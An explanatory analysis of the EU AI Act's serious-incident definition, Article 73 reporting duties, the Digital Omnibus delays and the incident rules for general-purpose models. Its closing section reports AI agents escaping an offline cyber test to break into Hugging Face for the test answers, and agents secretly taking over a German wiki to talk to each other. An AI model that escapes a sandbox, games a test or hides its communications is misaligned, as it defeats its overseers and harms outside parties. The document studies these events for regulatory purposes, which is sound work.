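# The "serious incident" category in the EU AI Act and the OECD's AI incident definitions

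## What counts as a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of June 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It uses the term "serious incident" for harmful events involving AI that some companies must report to public authorities. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has published non-binding definitions of AI incidents that closely resemble the EU's.

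Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as machinery, a lift or a medical device, or because people use it for a purpose on the Act's list, such as recruitment, credit scoring or running the electricity or water supply. The company that develops a system and markets it under its own name is the provider, and an organisation that uses the system in its own work is the deployer. When a bank buys credit-scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

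A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath chatbots and agents. The most capable of them count as models "with systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as models with very advanced computing capabilities that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society (Foo, 2025, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, Reuters). Their providers must report serious incidents too, under a different article, although the Act's definition of a serious incident refers to "systems" and is awkward to apply to models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only two jurisdictions, China and the EU, had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

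The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025 to help companies apply the reporting article for high-risk systems, gives several reasons for collecting incident reports. Reports let regulators spot a harmful pattern early and step in quickly, and they keep providers answerable for a product after its sale. The Commission also hopes that visible oversight will build public trust. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had given a more practical reason in its negotiating text of late 2022: providers should learn from how their systems behave in use, particularly systems that go on learning after they reach the market.

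The Commission's guidance is the fullest official interpretation of the definition, but it is still a draft. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have been published by early December. Even a final version would only be the Commission's interpretation and would not bind companies and courts as the Act does. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means.

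### The wording, and how it changed

Under Article 3(49), an event is a serious incident if it is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" and it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- point (a): "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health";
- point (b): "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure";
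- point (c): "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights";
- point (d): "serious harm to property or the environment".

Any one of them is enough. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, noted that many of these terms are vague or undefined and that industry had complained about this.

The definition of "serious incident" is vague partly because the Act defines neither "incident" nor "malfunctioning". The European Commission proposes to treat an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. It would define a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance that the provider stated in the technical documentation. The Commission advises against drawing a strict line between the two. Its examples, which cover both, are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

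That is a very low bar. Every statistical classifier misclassifies something, so whether an error counts as a serious incident depends almost entirely on whether it leads to one of the four harms. The bar looks oddly high, though, for a system that does exactly what its provider built it to do, since it has neither malfunctioned nor deviated from any plan. Yet the Commission's own examples of reportable events include a lending model that takes postcode as an input and systematically turns down applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods, and such a model may be working as built. Presumably the discriminatory result itself counts as the deviation, but the Commission does not say so explicitly, and a provider who wanted to avoid reporting could argue that it doesn't.

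An incident must also *lead to* harm, which excludes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The European Commission's original proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (April 2021), included near misses by defining a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to harm. If an engineer stopped an AI system controlling a power grid just before it wrecked a substation, the 2021 wording would cover the event but the enacted wording would not.

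The 2021 definition was also narrower in that it had no fundamental-rights point. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text from the Slovenian presidency, added one in November 2021, along with the words "or malfunctioning of an AI system". By 13 March 2024, when the European Parliament voted on the Act, "might have led" had been removed, so the definition no longer covered near misses. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) reprints the definition from that vote in an annex. That version refers to the "management *and* operation" of critical infrastructure, which the final Act changed to "management *or* operation", so a disruption of either is now enough.

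### Health, infrastructure, property and the environment

For harm to health, the European Commission draws on EU guidance on reporting accidents with medical devices. Serious harm includes life-threatening illness or injury, any new or prolonged hospital stay, and temporary or permanent impairment of a body structure or function. It also includes treatment to prevent such outcomes, such as a clinically relevant increase in the length of an operation. Chronic disease, harm to a foetus and birth defects also count. Psychological illness counts if it keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning.

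This is a fairly generous list, and it reaches well beyond what most people would call a disaster. One night in hospital would do.

Critical infrastructure is the opposite case. The Act takes the term from an earlier EU directive on the resilience of critical entities, where it means roughly any asset, facility, network or system that an essential service needs. A disruption has to be serious and it has to be irreversible. On seriousness the Commission is lenient: its examples run from an imminent threat to life, through the destruction of key infrastructure, to "disruption in social and economic activities", which could describe a bad morning on the railways. Irreversibility does the real filtering. The Commission's examples are

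- damage that requires the rebuilding of physical infrastructure, or that destroys specialised equipment which is not readily available;
- contamination of water, soil or air;
- the loss of essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, that nobody can reliably restore;
- the permanent disablement of a rail junction, power substation or landing station, where a replacement would take years;
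- the loss of a satellite whose replacement would also take years.

Several of these are, strictly speaking, reversible, since a country can build a new substation. The Commission seems to read "irreversible" as "not repairable within any useful time", which is sensible because the literal meaning would exclude almost everything. But a blackout that ends after two days still falls outside point (b), however many people it affects. It would count as a serious incident only if it led to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or one of the Act's other harms.

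The draft sets a numerical threshold for only one of the four harms, damage to property. The Commission considers such damage serious when it leaves the property unfit for its intended purpose. The cost of repair or the loss in value is "not decisive", but it should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a car that cost €20,000, that minimum is €1,000. A dent that costs €1,500 to repair exceeds it, but the car still drives, so the damage is probably not serious. The Commission also wants providers to weigh the property's cultural or historical significance, whether it can be restored, the effect on people's livelihoods, and knock-on effects on the surrounding area. It leaves open how much weight each factor should carry.

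For serious harm to the environment, the Commission's draft refers to two existing directives. The Environmental Liability Directive covers protected species and habitats, water, and land. The Environmental Crime Directive of 2024 concerns irreversible or long-lasting widespread damage, and it lists four factors for judging seriousness: the original condition of the environment, and the damage's duration, extent and reversibility. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads these references as presuming irreversible or long-lasting damage. This reading may be too strict, because duration is only one of the four factors in the draft, which also gives "contamination of environmental resources" as an example of serious harm without further conditions. The draft leaves the last bullet point in its list of examples empty, to be filled through the consultation.

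### Fundamental rights: the missing "serious"

Unlike points (a), (b) and (d), point (c) does not contain the word "serious". Read literally, point (c) covers any infringement of an EU-law obligation that protects fundamental rights if an AI system led to it, even if the infringement affected only one person slightly.

The European Commission notices the difference and interprets point (c) as if it also said "serious". It argues that, because the reporting duty applies only to *serious* incidents, an infringement should be reportable only if it interferes significantly, and "on a large scale", with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Without this limit, the Commission expects a flow of reports about events that require no action, or even attention, from the authorities.

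EU obligations that protect fundamental rights include all of data protection law, since the Charter protects personal data. On a literal reading, an AI recruitment tool that led a company to keep one applicant's CV a month too long could have caused a "serious incident", the same legal category as a death. It's hard to believe the legislators wanted that, and a flood of trivial reports would make it hard to spot serious problems early.

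The legal argument, that an infringement must be serious because only serious incidents are reportable, is weaker. It is circular, because Article 3(49) itself defines "serious incident". The legislators put "serious" in three of the definition's four points and left it out of the other, and lawyers ordinarily take such a difference to be deliberate. The OECD modelled its own list on the EU's but included the word, referring to a "serious violation of human rights" and a "serious breach of obligations".

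A further problem is that the Commission's draft does more than restore the missing word. It requires interference that is both significant and large-scale. If the police hold someone for a week because a face-recognition system matched the wrong photograph, the harm is serious by any ordinary standard, but it is not large-scale. The Commission's own biometric example is a system that *frequently* misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. The draft therefore makes point (c) narrower in this respect than point (a), where harm to one person is enough. If a filter is necessary, the word "serious" alone would exclude minor cases while still covering grave harm to one person.

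The draft's examples also seem inconsistent with its rule. To illustrate how an incident can indirectly cause one of the Act's serious harms, the Commission describes a credit-scoring system that wrongly flags one person as unreliable, after which a lender refuses that person a loan. This involves no death or infrastructure failure, and losing a loan is not damage to property as the draft uses the term. The only remaining harm is an infringement of fundamental rights, which the Commission says must be large in scale. The credit-scoring example in its passage on rights meets that requirement because the system excludes whole categories of people, such as those with names from a certain region or those who live in certain neighbourhoods.

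The two passages can be reconciled in two ways. The Commission may have meant the single loan only to illustrate a causal chain, in which a machine errs and a human acts on the error, without implying that the result is reportable. Or the single refusal may matter as a symptom. The same model scores every applicant, so one inexplicable refusal may be the first sign of a pattern affecting thousands. On that reading, a provider who hears of the refusal has to find out whether the error was a one-off before deciding that there is nothing to report. The second reading fits the early-warning purpose much better, but the text doesn't settle the question, and a provider with one complaint could defend acting on either reading.

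In several sectors, point (c) is the only part of the definition that still triggers reporting under the AI Act, so narrowing it narrows everything the Act adds there. Where companies already report incidents under equivalent EU rules, and for AI in medical devices, they have to report only fundamental-rights infringements under the Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) makes this point about financial services, where discriminatory loan decisions are the typical case.

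### Causation and user error

The definition includes harm that an incident *indirectly* leads to because AI systems rarely harm anyone by themselves. More often, harm occurs when a person acts on bad information from the system.

The European Commission applies a version of the "but-for" test. An incident is the cause if, without it, the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred, or more likely than not would not have. In the Commission's medical imaging example, a system analyses a scan incorrectly, a physician relies on the analysis and makes a wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. The system's error is a cause, even though the physician also played a part, because the physician would probably have treated the patient correctly if the analysis had been right. The causal link does not have to be certain, since Article 73 also covers a likely one.

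The Commission would count only incidents in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It would exclude those that stem from unexpected misuse or unexpected user errors. A tired doctor accepting the system's answer without checking it is highly foreseeable, so a resulting incident would count. An incident caused by a clinic running veterinary scans through a system meant for human patients probably would not.

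Article 3(49) contains no such limit. The limit would be reasonable if the aim is to learn about faults in products. But a regulator might also want to know what users do with a system, including things nobody expected, and errors of the same kind soon stop being unexpected when they recur. The provider also makes the first judgement about whether a user's mistake was foreseeable, and it has the most to lose from a report.

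### Harm from several systems at once

The but-for test works best with one system and one error. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) argues that the draft assumes this simple case. According to the paper, some of the worst risks come from AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little supervision) reacting to one another, and harm can build up over many small events with no single failure behind it. Two of the three authors work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which focuses on how AI systems interact.

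The but-for test can fail to identify a cause when several AI systems produce a harm together. Suppose ten AI agents trade electricity, and their reactions to one another cause a regional grid to collapse. If any nine of them would also have caused the collapse, then under the but-for test none of the ten caused it, and no provider has anything to report. Each agent may also have worked as its provider intended, which makes it hard to point to a malfunction. The Commission's phrase "in its concrete form" could avoid this result, because the collapse would have happened slightly differently with nine agents. But if that difference is enough, almost any participant in almost any event counts as a cause.

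Fernández Ashman and colleagues' real cases are less convincing than their logic. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other until prices rose without any agreement, and the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading erased nearly a trillion dollars in market value within minutes. Both are good examples of harm that can't be attributed to a single system. But higher fuel prices and falling share prices match none of the four harms as the Commission reads them, so neither case would qualify, regardless of causation. They also cite the cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers split the job into innocent-looking tasks for the company's model Claude. That case shows how harmless steps can add up to harm, but it mainly involves deliberate misuse of a general-purpose model, which the draft expressly leaves to other rules.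 Their hypothetical case of falsified data spreading through the networked AI systems that control a power grid fits the Act much better.

They also describe the guidelines as legally binding from August 2026, which is doubtful because, as already noted, the binding text is the Act's. The Act leaves more room than the draft guidelines for incidents involving several AI systems. It covers harm that a system "indirectly" leads to, and its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from "interaction with other systems", wording kept from the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The critics' request here is modest. They want the guidelines to state explicitly that unexpected behaviour can arise from the interaction of several AI systems as well as from one system alone. The OECD's definitions already refer to "one or more AI systems" and to a "series of events".

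## Who must report a serious incident with a high-risk system, to whom and how fast?

Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on sale) in each member state where the incident occurred. Providers will probably not have to send such reports before December 2027, because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that make a system high-risk.

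### The provider's deadlines

Under the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". It must report within a fixed number of days of becoming aware of the incident, even if its inquiry is unfinished.

| Event | Latest time for the report |
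|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |
| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after awareness |

The 15 days are a maximum, and the more serious the incident, the sooner the provider should report it. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system played a causal part. Suspicion requires less evidence than the reasonable likelihood that otherwise triggers the duty to report.

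It isn't obvious what a provider must know before the time limit starts to run, but it makes more sense to count from the day it learns of the harm and of its system's possible involvement than from the day it establishes that the system led to the harm. A provider could argue for the later date because, by definition, an event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to the harm. But the report is due immediately once the provider establishes that link, so an outer limit counted from the same day would have no effect.

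Under the Act, the reporting period starts when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If this means whichever of them learns first, most of a two-day period could pass before the provider hears of the incident. More likely, "where applicable" refers to cases in which the deployer has to report in the provider's place. In its draft guidance, the European Commission mostly counts from when the provider becomes aware, but in one passage it writes "provider/deployer".

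A provider that is short of time may send an incomplete report and complete it later. The Commission would expect providers to do this for an infrastructure disruption if nobody knows after two days whether it is irreversible. Authorities would then receive reports of some blackouts that prove repairable and so are not serious incidents under point (b).

A "widespread infringement" is a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. Article 3(61) describes two forms. In one, the people affected live in at least two member states other than the one where the breach originated or where the responsible company is based. In the other, the same operator commits the same kind of breach in at least three member states at once. The Act doesn't specify whether both are required, but either is presumably enough. The Commission adds that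 the breach must also be a serious incident. The Commission's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions.

### After the report

The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission applies this restriction to software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes in the components involved, and to overwriting training data, switching off monitoring tools or modifying logs.

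These duties can conflict, because the quickest way to stop a harm is often to patch the system, and a patch can destroy the evidence. The Act's requirement here is fairly light. The provider must inform the authorities before it makes the change, but it doesn't have to wait for their permission. The Commission also expects the provider to answer the authorities' messages within 24 hours.

The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance within seven days of receiving the report. These include ordering a withdrawal or recall when a product presents a serious risk. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not they have acted on it. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those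 rights, such as an equality body or a data protection authority.

### What deployers must do

The deployer often sees the harm first. Article 26(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires a deployer that has identified a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead, with the necessary changes. Law enforcement bodies do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

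Under the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours, and a provider counts as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours. A hospital or employer whose supplier has gone out of business could therefore have the full duty to report the incident, and to investigate a system it did not build, one day after first emailing the supplier.

Article 26(5) also imposes a broader duty that does not depend on harm. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system. The authorities could therefore learn about some near misses that fall outside the definition of a serious incident.

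### An example with dates

Suppose an Irish company sells a CV-screening tool to employers in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, and that all these duties already apply to it, although they don't yet.

On Monday 1 March, a Spanish employer discovers that the tool rejects nearly all applicants with names common in one ethnic minority, whatever their qualifications. On the Commission's reading of "immediately", the employer has to tell the provider by Tuesday, and then tell the Spanish authority. On Tuesday 2 March, the provider receives the message, checks its records and finds the same pattern in the other three countries. It must report to the authorities in all four countries by Thursday 4 March, or by Wednesday 3 March if the deadline is counted from the employer's discovery. If the reports arrive on 4 March, the authorities have until 11 March to take measures.

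The deadline is two days because the case looks like a widespread infringement. The Commission gives excluding candidates by ethnicity as an example of a reportable infringement of fundamental rights, and the same practice is going on in more than three member states. The provider could object that four employers, each in a different country, rejected the candidates, so no single operator committed the infringement in three states. The ordinary 15-day deadline would then apply, and the reports would be due on 17 March. The Commission's draft supports the shorter deadline because under it "act or omission" would cover anything causally related to the system, including supplying a biased tool to all four employers. A sensible provider would send four short reports by 4 March, even if its lawyers go on to dispute the deadline.

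If the provider wants to retrain the model on 5 March, it has to inform the authorities first. The employers can stop using the tool, which does not alter the evidence.

### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's general start date. Its recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

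Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in the amended Article 113, as set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Article 113 lists exceptions to that date, but none mentions Chapter IX, which contains Article 73. One exception postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* also gives 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 73, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* states that the Omnibus doesn't change the date of any obligation it does not address.

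In practice, Article 73 probably does not cover any systems yet, because it binds providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. One could argue, however, that Article 6 has been part of the Act since 2024 and can serve as a definition before it applies as a rule.

Article 111(2) is a much stronger argument that the reporting duty does not yet apply. As amended, it applies the Act to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new Chapter III date only if their design changes significantly from that date onwards. Almost every high-risk system now in use belongs to this group, and none can meet the condition before 2 December 2027. The legislators seem to have read it the same way. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the two later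 dates for "obligations on high-risk AI systems" and no separate date for reporting. Still, no provision explicitly delays reporting for these systems, and a provider whose system killed someone in early 2027 would be taking a risk if it relied on this argument and did not report the death.

The position is clearer for deployers because the Omnibus expressly postponed Section 3 of Chapter III, which contains Article 26. Even if a court held that Article 73 already binds providers, deployers would not yet have a duty under Article 26 to tell them about an incident.

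Article 111(2) will also exempt some systems sold long after 2027. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the exemption depends on when the *first* unit of a type and model reached the market, and later units of an unchanged design are exempt too. A company could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027, sell it unchanged for years, and never have to report a serious incident under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, because their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. The size of the gap depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies update most AI products often, but many updates are small.

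### Reports that go to the AI Office

The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. The amended Article 75 gives the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, exclusive charge of two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. Providers of high-risk systems in either group report serious incidents to the AI Office, with the same deadlines.

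For the first group, the legislators left national regulators in charge of AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and of certain systems from financial institutions, police and border authorities. Recruitment is not on this list, so if the Irish company in the example had built its tool on its own general-purpose model, it would send one report to the AI Office and none to the four national authorities.

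This is simpler for the company, but information may reach the affected countries more slowly. The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the provider's home state, here Ireland, where the tool harmed nobody. The German, French, Italian and Spanish market surveillance authorities would have to rely on the employers' notices under Article 26(5), or on cooperation with the AI Office.

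### Where other reporting laws already apply

Article 73(9) and (10) exempt some providers from reporting anything except fundamental-rights infringements. Paragraph 10 covers AI in medical devices, whose providers report these infringements to an authority that each member state chooses for the purpose. For deaths and injuries, they follow the medical-device regulations instead. Medical imaging software is normally a medical device, so the patient's injury in the Commission's imaging example would usually not be reportable under Article 73.

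Paragraph 9 concerns the uses listed in Annex III. It applies when the *provider* is subject to EU laws with equivalent reporting duties. The Commission discusses three such laws in its draft:

- the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, under which critical entities have 24 hours to report incidents that significantly disrupt an essential service or could do so;
- NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, with an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report up to a month after that;
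- the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), under which banks, insurers and other financial entities report major IT incidents.

The Commission concludes that only fundamental-rights infringements remain reportable under the AI Act for AI used in running power, gas, heating, water, road traffic and digital infrastructure. In one of its examples, a system that decides where to cut electricity in a shortage keeps cutting off poorer areas because it uses a proxy for household income. In another, a system ranks water pipes for replacement by a variable that correlates with residents' ethnicity.

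If that is right, the two-day deadline for infrastructure would cover few incidents, mainly disruptions caused by other kinds of high-risk system, such as an AI safety component in a power station's pressure equipment.

The wording of paragraph 9 supports a narrower conclusion. The two infrastructure directives mainly bind operators of essential services, which are often deployers under the AI Act. If a grid company builds its own load-balancing system, it is the provider and already reports under the directives, so the exemption applies. If it buys the system from a software firm that neither directive covers, that firm is the provider. The firm has no equivalent duty, so it must report an irreversible disruption within two days. Some suppliers, such as cloud companies, are subject to NIS2 themselves, and whether they are exempt depends on whether a duty to report cybersecurity incidents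 counts as equivalent.

Elsewhere in the same draft, the Commission seems to accept this narrower reading. If a provider learns of an irreversible disruption that its AI system caused and that an operator has reported under NIS2, the Commission advises the provider to treat it as a serious incident under the AI Act. That advice would have little point if infrastructure disruptions were no longer reportable. The narrower reading also serves the early-warning purpose better, because an operator's report concerns a failed service and may never reach the regulator responsible for the AI system, which other operators may also be using.

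The same problem arises in finance. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model is subject to DORA, but a software company that sells one to banks may not be. It matters less here because the main danger of credit scoring is discrimination, which must be reported whether or not DORA applies.

Article 73 does not cover some products that have their own safety laws, such as cars, aircraft and marine equipment. If a car's driving system kills a pedestrian, the manufacturer does not report the death under Article 73. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group, so the draft is out of date where it lists machinery with lifts and toys as subject to Article 73. The Commission must add requirements reflecting Article 73 to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Makers of lifts and toys may have to report the same incident twice, under the AI Act and under the law for their product. The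 Commission has promised to explain later how these duties interact, and how they overlap with data-breach notices and the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Fines

Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a list of provisions. The amended list, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, includes Article 26 but not Article 73. A deployer that fails to pass on news of an incident therefore risks a fine under Article 99(4), while a provider that fails to report the incident faces whatever penalty its member state has set under Article 99(1), which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

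A provider can be exposed to the larger fine indirectly, because the list includes the provider's obligations under Article 16. One of these is to have a quality management system, which must contain procedures for reporting serious incidents. A provider with no such procedures is exposed, but it is less clear that a provider with good procedures is exposed if it ignores them once.

The Omnibus, however, lets the AI Office impose fines at the Article 99(4) level for breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". A company that built its tool on its own general-purpose model could therefore face a far higher maximum fine than another company that missed the same deadline for the same kind of incident. Reporting can reduce a fine for the underlying breach, because authorities must consider whether the company notified them of it.

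### The unfinished guidance

Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published only a draft, on 26 September 2025, and took comments until 7 November. Its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* calls the draft a working document that does not prejudge the final decision. The Commission still listed the guidance as under preparation in its Omnibus proposal.

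The Commission published a draft reporting template with the guidance so that providers in every member state would give the authorities the same kinds of information. It also asked for suggestions on the template. The draft guidance is incomplete. The example for medical devices and the explanation of when a provider must involve the bodies that certify products are both blank, and the entry on the Commission's own role is a one-line note about an alert system.

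## What must providers of the most capable general-purpose models report?

Article 73 probably binds nobody yet, but the parallel duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 55(1)(c), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires them to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to the same maximum as under Article 99(4). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

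Few companies have this duty, because it applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk rules. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

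### A definition written for systems

Article 3(49) refers only to AI *systems*. On a strict reading, a model could therefore never have a serious incident, and the reporting duty in Article 55 would never apply.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) dealt with the problem in July 2025. In them, the AI Office applies the definition to any incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose *model* that directly or indirectly leads to one of the four harms in Article 3(49). This replaces "system" with "model" in the definition, which is hard to object to because the duty would otherwise be empty.

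The AI Office also counts serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". These include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's parameters, in which an intruder or the model itself copies them out of secure storage. This is a bolder reading, because Article 3(49) lists no such harm. The AI Office reasons that these breaches may bear on providers' other duties under Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to keep the model secure. But a link to other duties doesn't obviously change the meaning of a defined term, and a provider could contest the extension in court. The guidelines do not bind providers, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

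### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act doesn't set a deadline in days for reports about models. The deadlines come from Commitment 9 in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which providers may sign to show that they comply with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duty to report, but it must explain to the AI Office how it fulfills that duty and can expect more requests for information.

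| What the model's involvement led to | Latest time for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Except for the cybersecurity row, these deadlines match those in Article 73, although the Code has no separate deadline for widespread infringements. The starting point is clearer than in Article 73 because the days run from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. The provider needs only a reasonably likely suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the harm. The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

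The provider's initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and what is known about the model's role. It also includes the provider's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. A root-cause analysis can come later, as can any patterns from the provider's monitoring that seem connected to the incident.

The provider must send an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For example, if a provider learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious breach, the initial report is due by 6 March. If the provider files it that day, an update is due by 3 April. If the provider resolves the incident on 10 April, the final report is due by 9 June. The provider must keep its records for at least five years.

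An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures to rectify the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The provider will usually be the first to judge whether it has done so. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points to a related weakness: the EU rules don't require an independent investigation, so the company whose model was involved provides the account of what went wrong.

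The Code is more explicit than the guidelines about cybersecurity. It covers breaches that a model's *involvement* led to, which include attacks by the model on other people's computers as well as attacks on the computers it runs on. But neither document explains when a breach is "serious". Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* gives the criteria for reporting as an example of where the Code leaves providers some leeway.

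The Code's glossary creates another difficulty, because it gives the Act's definition of a term precedence over any competing reading of the Code. A signatory could therefore argue that a breach without any of the four harms is not a serious incident, even though the table of deadlines implies otherwise. This argument is somewhat strained, since the signatory would have committed to a five-day limit for such breaches, but it might still succeed in court.

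Signatories don't have to file incident reports for near misses. However, a signatory must update its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, if a near miss materially undermines that justification. This applies even if the near miss involved another company's similar model. Under the Code, the company need only complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time", but it must then send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. This route is slower than an incident report and depends on the company's own judgement of how much the near miss weakens its justification.

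The Commission published a form for incident reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) summarised the Commission's stated aim as consistent and transparent reporting. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has given an assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Providers submit reports through EU SEND, a secure platform for documents.

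### Three incidents at OpenAI

The rules got their first real test in 2026, from incidents in which AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed that its own agents were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing the offensive cyber abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, in an environment without internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, apparently without human instruction.

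An unauthorised intrusion into another company's servers fits the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches well. OpenAI has signed the Code, and its statement of 21 July shows that it knew by then that its models were involved. On this reading, its initial report was due by 26 July at the latest. OpenAI did notify the AI Office.

The German wiki is a less clear case. Outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months. The agents communicated with each other through the site and wrote about 18,000 posts on it. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged the episode and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the models had acted in ways nobody intended. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters report in which Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident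 report. Regnier would not say when OpenAI submitted it. The date matters because the events took place in the spring and OpenAI's leadership had known of them for weeks before the company confirmed them publicly.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, contradicts this by listing the wiki among the incidents that OpenAI had not reported. It cites Euractiv's own article from earlier in the month, so OpenAI may have filed the report between the two articles. TNW's version is probably better because it relies on a named official's confirmation of the filing.

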